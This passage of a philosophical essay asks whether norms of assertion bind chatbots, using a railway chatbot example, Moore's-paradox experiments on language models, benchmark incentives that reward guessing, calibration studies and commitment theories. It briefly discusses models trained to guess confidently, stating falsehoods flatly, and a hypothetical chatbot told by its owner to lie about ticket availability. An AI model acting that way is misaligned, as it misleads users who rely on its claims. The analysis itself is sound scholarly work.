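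This also limits what we can learn about Williamson's norm from how people police one another. Graham suggests that one principle people enforce is, roughly, that you should give others information they need if you have it. That principle requires people to speak, which Williamson's norm never does.

### The tourist and the fox

A norm can be in force in a place without binding everything in it. The rule that traffic keeps left binds a tourist who drives there without ever having agreed to it, but not a fox running along the same road. García-Carpintero likewise distinguishes what puts a norm in force in a community from what makes it bind an agent on a particular occasion. Some norm of truthfulness is plainly in force between passengers and ticket clerks. Whether it binds a chatbot that answers the same questions depends on which of four possible grounds a speaker needs in order to be bound.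 The table applies each ground to the railway chatbot, a base model and a talking clock with a recorded voice.

| Ground | Railway chatbot | Base model | Talking clock | Strongest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker accepts the norm | disputed | no | no | a swindler who despises honesty but still lies |
| The community holds the speaker to it | partly | no | no | a king who has the sea whipped |
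| The norm serves a function that keeps the practice going | yes | no | yes | a bee that dances in the wrong direction |
| A designer imposes the norm | yes, if the instructions include it | no | only as a specification | a chatbot that its owner has told to lie |

Acceptance is the most demanding of these grounds. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems like language models can't accept norms. On its account, developers can configure a model to follow a rule such as "do not output X", but a norm such as "do not assert without sufficient evidence" requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and no finite list of rules covers every case. That claim about lists is plausible, but developers don't train a model by giving it a list. They reward it for good answers in many cases, and it generalises from them, with varying success, to cases that nobody foresaw. The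 argument doesn't show that a disposition acquired in this way could never amount to accepting a norm.

Anagnou and Salge object to starting from human capacities. Researchers who look only for the psychology behind human norms will find norms in machines only where machine and human psychology overlap, and that overlap may be small or nonexistent. They recommend looking for norms in a group's behaviour first and asking about mechanisms later. This is sensible advice for detecting norms among artificial agents, but we can't use it to determine whether a norm that exists among people binds a chatbot that talks to them.

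A norm of assertion can apply to people who don't accept it. A swindler who thinks honesty is for fools still lies to his customers when he sells them tickets for a train that doesn't exist. García-Carpintero requires only that speakers commit themselves to being answerable to the norm, and the swindler may do so, since his trick works only if his customers expect him to tell the truth. But then their expectations do more to explain why the norm applies to him than any attitude of his own.

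A community seems to put a norm of assertion in force by holding speakers to it. Passengers hold a railway chatbot to the truth, up to a point. They object when it gives a wrong time and expect it to correct the mistake, although a passenger who wants a meaningful apology will probably write to the company. Nobody treats a base model this way, since its users expect likely text rather than information. People say that a talking clock is wrong, but they reset it without reproaching it.

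*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes up the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that people keep score of what speakers have committed themselves to. It treats normative standing as a position that people confer in keeping score, not a capacity that a system has or lacks. Yet it denies this standing to artificial systems because people assess their outputs while the systems keep no score themselves. These claims are in tension, because standing depends partly on a capacity if a speaker must be able to keep score. If standing depends only on what people confer, they could confer it on a chatbot, and Löhr takes seriously the possibility that they should widen their notion of responsibility to do so.

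A speaker's capacities do seem to matter, because a community can hold the wrong things to its norms. Herodotus says that the Persian king Xerxes had the Hellespont whipped after a storm destroyed his bridges. Even if every Persian had reproached the water, it would have had no obligation to stay calm. Holding something to a norm seems to bind it only if it can respond to being held to that norm. *AI assertion* sets a related condition, that others be able to sanction the speaker.

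The functional ground has the opposite fault, since it ignores whether anyone holds the speaker to a norm. Graham allows that learning and manufacture can give things functions, and he does not require competition between variants. A chatbot that a company keeps running because it informs passengers therefore qualifies easily. A base model doesn't, because developers keep it for its ability to predict text. But a talking clock qualifies as fully as the chatbot, and so does a honeybee's dance, even though a bee that sends the others the wrong way has only failed to do what its dance is for and has not broken an obligation.

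Designers can impose rules on artificial agents. A developer may write down how its models should behave, and the railway company may instruct the chatbot to give only times that are in the timetable. A clockmaker's requirement that a clock keep good time is different, because it is a standard for the people who make the clock, not a rule the clock can follow. Relying on designers is a problem because they can impose any rule they like. Suppose a dishonest company tells its chatbot to say that the cheap tickets have sold out whenever they haven't. The chatbot would obey its designer's rule each time it misled a passenger, yet passengers would have the same complaint as before, because the norm they rely on is their own and the company can't repeal it.

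The most defensible answer combines two of these. A norm of assertion binds a speaker if a community holds the speaker to it and the speaker can respond to the difference between keeping it and breaking it. On this account the norm binds the swindler, who knows the difference and exploits it, but not the Hellespont, the bee or the clock. The function of assertion explains why communities have such a norm.

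Whether the norm applied to the chatbot when it answered "23:10" depends on how it handles objections. If it withdraws that answer when the passenger points to the timetable, but keeps a correct time when a passenger wrongly disputes it, then the norm plausibly applied to it and the reply was an assertion by Williamson's definition. If it gives way to anyone who sounds displeased, it is responding to displeasure rather than to the norm, and only the company can be held to the norm.

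## How language models perform against norms of assertion

Experiments can help determine whether a speaker can respond to the difference between keeping a norm and breaking it. They can test whether a language model conforms to a norm, knows it, and is guided by it. A model conforms to a norm if its statements satisfy the norm, for whatever reason. It knows the norm if it can correctly judge what the norm allows. It is guided by the norm if what the norm requires helps explain what the model says. An accurate station clock conforms to the truth norm without knowing it, while a swindler knows the norm and ignores it.

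These tests help to show which speakers can respond to a norm, but none of them shows that a norm binds the model. A driver in Calais may know that the British keep left but is not required to do so. A rule can also guide someone it no longer binds, as a retired guard may still polish his shoes every morning because the railway once required it.

### Robin and the side gate

It sounds odd to say "The last train leaves at 23:10, but I don't believe that it does." This oddity, known as Moore's paradox, seems to depend on the speaker asserting the first half. If so, such a sentence should not sound odd when the speaker isn't asserting that half.

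Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise this. Eleven of their 12 models have downloadable weights and come from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families. The other is Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model answered both with and without "reasoning", in which it writes out its working first. Each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", appeared in a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ("…but that's okay") and a contradiction ("…but it isn't"). The models had to say whether a speaker called Robin made sense.

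Every model except Claude Haiku with reasoning on accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank them. Reasoning lowered every family's acceptance rate for the Moorean sentence, but by very different amounts. With reasoning on, the Qwen models and Haiku mostly rejected the sentence, while the K2 and Gemma models still accepted it about half the time.

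A model might simply have memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. To test this, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half in three versions and put harmless material between the halves in two others. No model family accepted the altered sentences more often than the original, though a few individual models did.

They also kept the words and changed the act. In this version a teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Compared with a version in which Robin just makes a comment, reading aloud changed the share of "yes" answers as follows:

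| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| The coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The lower two rows are controls. If the classroom story made models more tolerant of everything, the coherent sentence would have gained as much. If it made them more tolerant of Moorean sentences in general, the remark about Robin's turn, which isn't on the worksheet, would also have gained as much. The second control is slightly unfair because the story makes it obvious that it is Robin's turn, which gives the disbelief another reason to seem strange, but the gap is still large. An actor can shout "Fire!" with or without claiming that there is a fire, and these models respond to the same kind of difference when a story makes it explicit.

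### Speakers and listeners

Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation, to find out how the language models reach these judgements. The framework starts with a literal listener, who considers every situation in which a sentence is true. A speaker then prefers sentences that would help this listener identify the speaker's actual situation. Finally, a more sophisticated listener works out which situations would have led such a speaker to choose that sentence.

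Suppose Robin is talking about a glass skywalk, and can say that it is safe, that it isn't safe, that she doesn't know whether it is safe, or the Moorean sentence "It's safe, but I don't believe that." Four situations are equally likely:

| Robin's situation | Is the Moorean sentence true? | Chance that a speaker who cares only about truth says it | Under an evidence norm | Under a belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
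| Informed: it is safe, and she has checked and believes it | no | 0 | ruled out | ruled out |
| Clueless: it is safe, but she has no evidence and no view | yes | 3/8 | ruled out | ruled out |
| Frightened: it is safe and her evidence shows it, but it looks dangerous and she believes it isn't safe | yes | 3/8 | allowed | ruled out |
| Reading aloud: it isn't safe and she knows it, but the notes in her hand say it is | no | 0 | allowed | allowed |

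Clueless Robin's 3/8 chance of choosing the Moorean sentence depends on how informative each true sentence is to the literal listener. Three of the four sentences are true for Robin. "It's safe" is true in three situations, so it gives the listener a 1/3 chance of picking the right one. "I don't know" and the Moorean sentence are each true in two, so each gives a 1/2 chance. Robin chooses sentences in proportion to these chances, so the probability of the Moorean sentence is (1/2) ÷ (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 3/8. A listener who reasons about this speaker will conclude that Robin is either clueless or frightened, with equal probability.

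That is the wrong answer, because clueless Robin should not say that the skywalk is safe, and Robin reading aloud may say it even though it is false. The last two columns correct this by using a norm to determine which sentences are available. The evidence norm lets Robin assert only what her evidence justifies, and the belief norm only what she believes. Neither applies when she is reading aloud. A listener who assumes the evidence norm will infer that Robin is frightened or reading, and one who assumes the belief norm will infer that she is reading.

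Zheng and colleagues expanded the four situations to twelve, using the models' suggestions about why Robin might have said each sentence. Each model then rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in a given situation (the "speaker" task). In a separate "listener" task, it rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said.

As speakers, the models considered more than whether a statement was literally true. None had clueless Robin say that the skywalk was safe. In cases like frightened Robin's, nearly all expected her to say that it wasn't safe, against her own evidence. Only the belief norm permits that assertion. The Qwen and Gemma models and Haiku fitted the belief norm best, while K2 models with reasoning fitted the evidence norm equally well.

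As listeners, the models did not consistently rule out the situations they had ruled out as speakers. In the frightened case, Claude Haiku with reasoning gave 61% of its ratings as a speaker to "It isn't safe" and only 7% to the Moorean sentence. As a listener given the Moorean sentence, it gave that situation 15%, nearly twice an even share among the twelve situations. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent in every situation. Depending on the model family, listeners accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers without reasoning, and between 27% and 58% with reasoning.

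### A fact about sentences or a requirement on speakers

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned Moore's paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". They support this with 1,741 samples of the models' written reasoning. When the models had no context, 70% of the samples went straight from a rule, such as "this is Moore's paradox", to a rejection. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models mostly accepted it by reinterpreting it, for example as a report of what the notes say. No sample worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. (Written reasoning need not reflect what produces an answer, so Zheng and colleagues treat it as further behaviour and not as proof of a mechanism.)

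The conclusion is too strong. In 48% of the samples, the output included the statement that sincere assertion implies belief, which is a requirement on speakers. The reading-aloud result is also evidence against the conclusion, since a fact about a sentence would hold regardless of who said it or why. The evidence better supports the view that the models have learned the requirement and often apply it as a rule of thumb instead of working out its consequences.

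The mismatch between the two roles also has an innocent explanation. The framework treats a forbidden sentence as one a speaker would never say, but people often break norms of assertion. A listener who hears Robin say something she shouldn't have said may reasonably ask why she said it, and a good answer is that she was frightened on a skywalk. Zheng and colleagues gave the rating tasks only to models, so nobody knows whether people would be more consistent.

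The finding about the belief norm calls for similar caution. The models rated how *likely* Robin was to say each sentence, not whether she was entitled to say it. Frightened people do say that safe bridges are unsafe, so even someone who thinks Robin ought to follow her evidence could reasonably predict that she will call the bridge unsafe.

These experiments are good evidence that fairly small models know something about what asserting requires. They don't show whether that knowledge guides the models' own statements, because every question was about Robin.

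### What grading rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the process that shapes what models say trains them to guess. They published a later version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Some errors arise before a model is graded, because some facts, such as a person's birthday or the departure time of a particular late train, follow no pattern from which a base model could work them out. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. They add that a finished product can avoid such errors by saying "I don't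 know".

Grading then discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know. Most benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a chatbot gives 23:10 a 30% chance of being right. Answering earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the chatbot does better to answer, even at 3%. A model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plainer account of the same research, notes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They matter because developers try to score well on them.

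The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to announce a confidence threshold, t, and make each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should say that it doesn't know. The table shows the expected score for answering at several thresholds:

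| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

At least one prominent benchmark already penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which amounts to t = 0.5. In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 out of 100. It gets 79% right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. So when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, compared with only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A threshold of 0.5 does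 little to encourage such restraint, since it rewards flatly stating things that are barely more likely than not.

Developers can also change the rewards used in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training a model with right-or-wrong rewards tends to make its confidence less accurate. In the paper's method, the model states a confidence with each answer, and training subtracts a Brier score from the reward. This score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 80% confidence loses 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. On average, the model loses least by stating its real chance of being right. This training improved both accuracy and confidence estimates.

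### Thresholds compared with norms

An assertion can meet a confidence threshold and still violate the knowledge norm. In the lottery example, "Your ticket didn't win" is probable enough to meet any threshold in the table, and a bigger lottery would make it probable enough to meet a higher one, but the knowledge norm still forbids asserting it. A model trained on thresholds would learn to assert such things without qualification, so anyone who thinks that assertion requires knowledge should expect it to make improper assertions even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

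The reasonable-belief norm is closer, but it requires confidence to be justified, whereas the threshold only requires it to be high. A chatbot that is 95% sure of the 23:10 because of an old detective story meets the threshold of t = 0.9 without any good evidence. Over many questions, the penalties would push such a model towards better-founded confidence, since unfounded confidence loses points. But on any single question, a correct answer scores the same whether the belief behind it was reasonable or lucky.

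The scoring also separates whether an answer is true from whether it was reasonable to give, two things that philosophers argue about in the case of the stolen cat. Under t = 0.75, the cat's owner loses 3 points because his answer is false and the grader checks only for truth. Yet answering was the right policy, given how sure he reasonably was. DeRose draws much the same distinction between two kinds of propriety, but here it follows from the arithmetic.

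None of this makes the scoring rule a norm of assertion. A penalty steers a model's training, but a model that guesses despite the penalty has only made a bad bet. Graders could equally reward flattery. If training on thresholds worked, it would dispose a chatbot to act in line with the norm passengers already hold it to, which would make it easier for that norm to guide the chatbot.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

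Thresholds help only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Researchers usually test this by prompting it to state its confidence in its answers. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unanswerable. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question.

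Results for the GPT-5.6 Sol models show how much depends on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. On questions that required finding evidence in documents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found it about 98% confident and right about 82% of the time. The largest gap comes from open problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had the Ultra version pick conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that the researchers counted, it gave itself an average chance of 62% and settled nine, or 10%. Settling nine open conjectures is impressive, but it had in effect predicted 54. (These were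 forecasts of success, which differ from confidence in an answer already given.)

Newer models are often better calibrated, but not reliably. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own programming scores by about 20 points on average. The later Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated its own scores, typically by more than 10 points. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found two GPT-6 models overconfident by 16 and 18 points when judging whether texts contained hallucinations, and concluded that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model.

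Calibration also varies by language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared seven languages and found that models were best calibrated in English. The probabilities a model assigned internally to the possible answers were a better guide to its accuracy than anything it said about its confidence, and stated percentages were the worst guide. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) also found stated confidence less reliable on a knowledge test in African languages, where it differed from accuracy by an average of 56 points, compared with 43 for internal probabilities. In English the two gaps were about equal.

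Poorly calibrated numbers can still be informative. The mathematical conjectures to which the model gave at least a 75% chance were more than three times as likely to fall as the rest. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 guessed who had written a text and put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Someone can learn to interpret a model's numbers after seeing hundreds of its answers, but a passenger asking about one train doesn't have that experience.

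Users usually get no confidence figure with an answer. DeVilling (2025) points out in *The Polite Liar* that a model can be perfectly calibrated when asked for its confidence and still mislead people if it states everything flatly. Suppose it is 70% confident in each of fifty answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence is well calibrated, but a user who accepts all fifty unqualified statements will believe fifteen falsehoods. Checking whether a model's wording reflects its confidence is a better test of whether a norm of assertion guides it than asking for percentages, because the check concerns how the model phrases its answers. In "The last train leaves at 23:10. My confidence in this is 55%", the second sentence withdraws much of the assurance given by the first, though the pair is not quite Moorean.

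If the railway chatbot was unlikely to be right about the 23:10 train, it should have said it wasn't sure, and its unqualified reply failed both the reasonable-belief norm and any sensible threshold for the probability of being right. That would be poor performance for a speaker bound by such a norm, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot was bound by one or whether it made a claim.

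## Commitment and the public record of claims

When a ticket clerk says that the last train leaves at 23:10, the passenger gains the right to ask how the clerk knows, to repeat the time to a friend on the clerk's authority, and to complain if it is wrong. She has these rights however good or bad the clerk's evidence is. On the commitment view, a sentence becomes a claim because the speaker takes on this kind of liability by uttering it. The liability follows from the assertion, whereas the knowledge norm and its rivals concern what speakers need before they make one.

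The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract. He wrote that people who assert a falsehood are liable to "the penalties of the social law" unless they have a sufficient excuse (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Later philosophers have tried to specify what people commit themselves to when they assert something.

### Keeping score

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), the most elaborate version of the view, describes conversation as a game in which speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. Commitments are what a speaker has to answer for, and entitlements are the commitments the speaker has a right to. A clerk who guesses a time is as committed to it as one who has checked, but isn't entitled to it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as when one gives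 the time as 23:10 and the other gives it as 22:40. For Brandom (2018), understanding a remark means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it and what is incompatible with it.

On this account, an assertion obliges the speaker to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and authorises hearers to assert whatever follows from it. If the passenger tells a friend that they can stay at dinner until 22:50, and the friend asks how she knows, she can refer the friend to the clerk.

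The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin had proposed a simpler device in 1970. Each party to a dialogue has a "commitment store", a list of statements that changes according to rules for each kind of move. Making a statement adds it to the speaker's store, and also to the hearer's unless the hearer objects at once. Nobody has to believe what is in their store. An observer could therefore keep the lists for a person and a program by following their conversation.

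### Five moves about one train

Suppose the passenger had questioned the chatbot's reply before going to dinner. It is Sunday, and 23:10 is the weekday time. The table shows both records through five moves, in Brandom's terms.

| Move | Chatbot's record | Passenger's record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: the chatbot gives 23:10 as the time of tonight's last train | Committed to 23:10, and entitled to it by default | May repeat 23:10 on the chatbot's authority |
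| Challenge: the passenger asks how it knows, since a friend's phone shows 22:40 | Still committed to 23:10, but its entitlement is in doubt | Committed to what the phone shows, but to neither time |
| Defence: the chatbot cites a timetable page that lists a 23:10 | Also committed to what the page lists; entitled to 23:10 again for now | May rely on 23:10 again, or question the page |
| Second challenge: the passenger points out that the page covers weekdays and today is Sunday | Committed to 23:10 without entitlement | Committed to its being Sunday and to what the page covers |
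| Retraction: the chatbot withdraws 23:10 and gives 22:40 | Committed to 22:40 and still to what the page lists | May repeat 22:40, but no longer 23:10 |

Neither challenge removes the chatbot's commitment to 23:10. A challenge affects the speaker's entitlement, but the commitment lasts until the speaker withdraws it. The retraction removes only the false time, because the weekday page does list a 23:10.

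In the original case, the passenger said nothing and went to dinner. Under Hamblin's rule, her silence added the 23:10 claim to her own commitment store too, so she would have had to answer for it if she had repeated it to someone else.

Philosophers disagree about whether the passenger's opening question is a challenge. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, reports that Brandom counts only assertions incompatible with the original claim as challenges. The passenger's remark about a phone showing 22:40 isn't strictly incompatible with a 23:10 train, because the phone may be wrong. Marsili finds Brandom's view too narrow, since "How do you know?" creates a clearer expectation of reasons than a flat denial does.

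A retraction also can't undo the effects of the original claim. It ends the duty to defend 23:10, but if the passenger has already passed that time on to the friend, someone still has to correct it. If the friend has missed a train as a result, the friend still has grounds for complaint.

### Defend or retract

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Michael Rescorla thinks that no norm governs the making of assertions. In his view, the only norms apply afterwards, when a speaker whose claim is challenged must either defend it or take it back.

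This view avoids the disputes about lotteries and stolen cats. The man who said he had a cat at home broke no norm by saying so. He would break one only if he refused to withdraw the claim when a friend pointed to the broken window. The view also makes machines easier to judge, because anyone can see whether a program defends or retracts what it has said.

But on Rescorla's view, a swindler who withdraws each lie as soon as a customer challenges it never breaks a norm of assertion. Rescorla can answer that the swindler breaks a general moral norm against deceiving people. That answer works less well for a chatbot that makes up a departure time without any plan to deceive. Since the passenger never challenged the 23:10 departure time, Rescorla's view implies that the chatbot did nothing wrong *as an asserter*, however it arrived at that time.

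MacFarlane combines a truth norm with a stricter retraction rule, which requires speakers to retract an assertion that turns out not to be true, even if nobody has challenged it. A clerk who discovers the mistake at 22:00 should try to reach the passenger. If the company corrects its timetable data at 22:00, the chatbot will give new passengers the right time, but it will not contact the earlier ones unless someone has built it to. By MacFarlane's rule this is a serious defect, and it cannot be seen in the conversation with the passenger.

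### What commitment leaves out

Marsili separates two liabilities that "commitment" covers. Speakers are *accountable* for a content if others may criticise them when it is false. They are *discursively responsible* for it if they must show that it is true when someone legitimately challenges it.

A speaker can be open to criticism for a false claim without having to give reasons for it, and the reverse is also possible. In one of Marsili's examples, someone at a dinner bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together, while knowing that both have ordinary reasons for being away. The speaker can brush off "How do you know?" by saying that it was only a guess, but the other guests may rightly criticise the speaker once they learn the truth. Opponents can demand reasons from someone who has agreed to argue that eating children is commendable, but they can't complain that the thesis is false.

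A speaker can take on both liabilities without making a claim. Pagin imagines someone who says, "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed." The speaker accepts criticism if Socrates did exist and promises to defend the proposition, but seems to be announcing a liability instead of saying anything about Socrates. The speaker could even add "and he did exist" without logical contradiction.

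Marsili therefore defines assertion by three conditions. A speaker asserts p if and only if the speaker:

1. utters an expression with the content p;
2. thereby presents p as true;
3. thereby becomes both accountable and discursively responsible for p.

The first condition excludes hints, which commit speakers to things they haven't put into words. In Marsili's sense, an act presents its content as true if the act is correct only when the content is true. This excludes the announcement about Socrates, which isn't incorrect just because he existed. Guesses present their content as true but fail the final condition.

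A speaker can be committed to a claim even when nobody should challenge it. Mourners shouldn't interrupt a eulogy to ask whether the speaker really loved the dead woman, but only because politeness and kindness override their right to ask. Marsili treats excuses similarly. Galileo deserved no blame for declaring that the Sun goes round the Earth, because he was forced to, but he would have deserved it if he had spoken freely.

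The chatbot's reply about the 23:10 train clearly had the right kind of content for a claim. It also presented that content as true, since the reply was incorrect if no such train ran that night. But a departure board also meets both conditions, so whether the chatbot made a claim depends on whether it can be accountable and discursively responsible.

### After the conversation ends

Chatbots can make every move in the table, although they have not always made them well. In July 2024, Piwek asked two chatbots, both now old, to multiply large numbers and then disputed their answers (*Are conversational large language models speakers?*, 2024). Google's Gemini always conceded, even when the user was plainly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o said after every challenge that it would calculate again. Piwek thought that neither behaved like a speaker who cares what others make of its contribution, but this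 is unfair to GPT-4o. A clerk who checks the timetable again whenever a passenger doubts it is answering the challenge properly, whether or not the clerk cares what the passenger thinks.

Retracting a claim may be harder than defending it. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asked a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated its answer as a set of commitments. Muhammad then stipulated a finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revision, but Muhammad writes that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". In Hamblin's terms, it is unclear which statements the model removed from its commitment store. This was one short answer from one model, so it establishes little about chatbots in general.

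A log may preserve the conversation after the passenger closes the window, but the chatbot's commitment normally has no effect on what it tells anyone else. The same model may at that moment be giving another passenger a different time. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, contrasts this with a human speaker, who is a single individual that maintains itself and can't be restored from a backup. If the chatbot's answer of 23:10 is a commitment, it is unclear who or what is committed.

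One candidate is the program as it runs in this conversation. It can defend and retract its claims, but it no longer exists by the time the passenger is on the platform. Another is the underlying model, which may be answering questions for hundreds of companies, and which its developer may replace next month. People can stop using a model that gives bad answers, and developers can retrain it, but Schlangen points out that this makes it accountable only "in aggregate". The model still isn't accountable to this passenger for what it said about the train.

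The last candidate is the railway's chatbot considered as a product, which keeps its name and its place on the website when the company switches to a new model. This is the most plausible of the three. A clerk who forgets what he told a passenger is still committed to it, because other people can remember it for him, so memory is not an obstacle for the chatbot either. A commitment can also attach to an office and pass from one holder to the next, which is why a new stationmaster may have to honour a notice that the previous one put up. But he has to honour it because the railway company backs the office. If the chatbot's commitments survive in the same way, they look very much like the company's.

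Marsili argues that people who post anonymously on the internet may be impossible to sanction in practice but are still committed to what they say, because anyone who discovered their identity could rightly blame them. So the practical difficulty of sanctioning a chatbot doesn't rule out commitment. But an anonymous post was written by someone who could be identified, whereas the passenger could trace her answer to a particular model on a particular server and still not know whom to blame.

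### Matching norms and taking part in them

Schlangen's objection to machine speakers began with a more general argument about language in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), which distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A captioning program that outputs "There is a tiger" when given a picture of a tiger conforms to a norm of English. A person who says the same thing treats the norm as a reason, and others can deny that it applies, since the animal may be a large tabby cat, or ask why anyone should accept it. Participating in a norm means being able to offer it as a reason, to question it, and to revise it when others object.

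Conversation often involves repair, an effort to sort out a problem of speaking or understanding. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of the attempts at speech by children aged 12 to 18 months led to some kind of repair. In another study, which compared several languages, repair occurred on average about once every 1.4 minutes. Occasionally a dispute over what a word covers reaches a court, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes.

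One objection is that a sufficiently accurate system would never need repair, so nobody could tell whether it was participating in the practice or only conforming to its norms. Schlangen replies that this assumes a single correct set of norms that developers could find in their data. No such set exists for a word like "weed", since gardeners disagree about which plants are weeds. The reply is convincing about weeds but less so about departure times, for which the timetable is authoritative. Even there it has some force, because a passenger and a chatbot could agree about every departure and still dispute whether a replacement bus counts as the last train.

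A more serious objection is that chatbots have changed. In 2022 Schlangen illustrated the problem with GPT-3. When someone held up two objects and asked which was green, it repeated a remark about green being refreshing. Current chatbots ask what a user means, defend a definition and give it up for a better one. Schlangen suggested that a system would be on the way to more meaningful language use if it had a coherent set of norms, could explain itself by them and could react to corrections. By that standard, chatbots have made considerable progress.

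His argument of 2025 therefore relies on a different premise:

1. Assertion requires personhood, because it requires commitment, and a commitment has to have consequences for the speaker who breaks it.
2. Language models are not persons.
3. Therefore language models do not assert.

On this view, a chatbot's output can make hearers believe it but doesn't entitle them to. Schlangen also presents a second argument, which starts from the same premise that assertion requires personhood, adds that language models assert, and concludes that they are persons. Anyone who finds both arguments' conclusions hard to accept has a reason to doubt the shared premise. Whether a commitment needs a speaker who can be harmed is a separate dispute. Either way, the change from 2022 is significant, because the earlier requirement was an ability that a program might acquire through better training, whereas training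 alone can't make a program a person in Schlangen's sense.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but regards this as simulation. Children learn to speak from people who treat their mistakes as wrong and hold them answerable. He thinks that models, even after training on human feedback, respond only to statistical norms about which words go together.

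The comparison with children supports Sambrotta less than he thinks. A one-year-old who calls a cow a dog isn't yet answerable for anything, but parents correct the child as if it were, and the child gradually becomes a speaker. If being treated as answerable can help make a child answerable, Sambrotta needs to explain why it couldn't do the same for a program that responds to correction. Statistical training doesn't settle this, since Brandom's commitments depend on how people treat one another, not on how they learned to talk. But a chatbot that loses its record of every conversation can keep track of other speakers' commitments only briefly.

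### Defining a claim in software

Engineers faced a practical version of these questions in the 1990s, when they needed a standard meaning for each type of message so that programs from different makers could communicate. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international standards body, produced the best known of the resulting agent communication languages. FIPA (2002) defines 22 communicative acts, including "request", "propose" and "inform". Each message has a label for the act and a separate field for the content, which separates force from content almost as clearly as Frege's notation does.

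The definition of "inform" has two parts. Suppose agent *i* sends agent *j* the content φ:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

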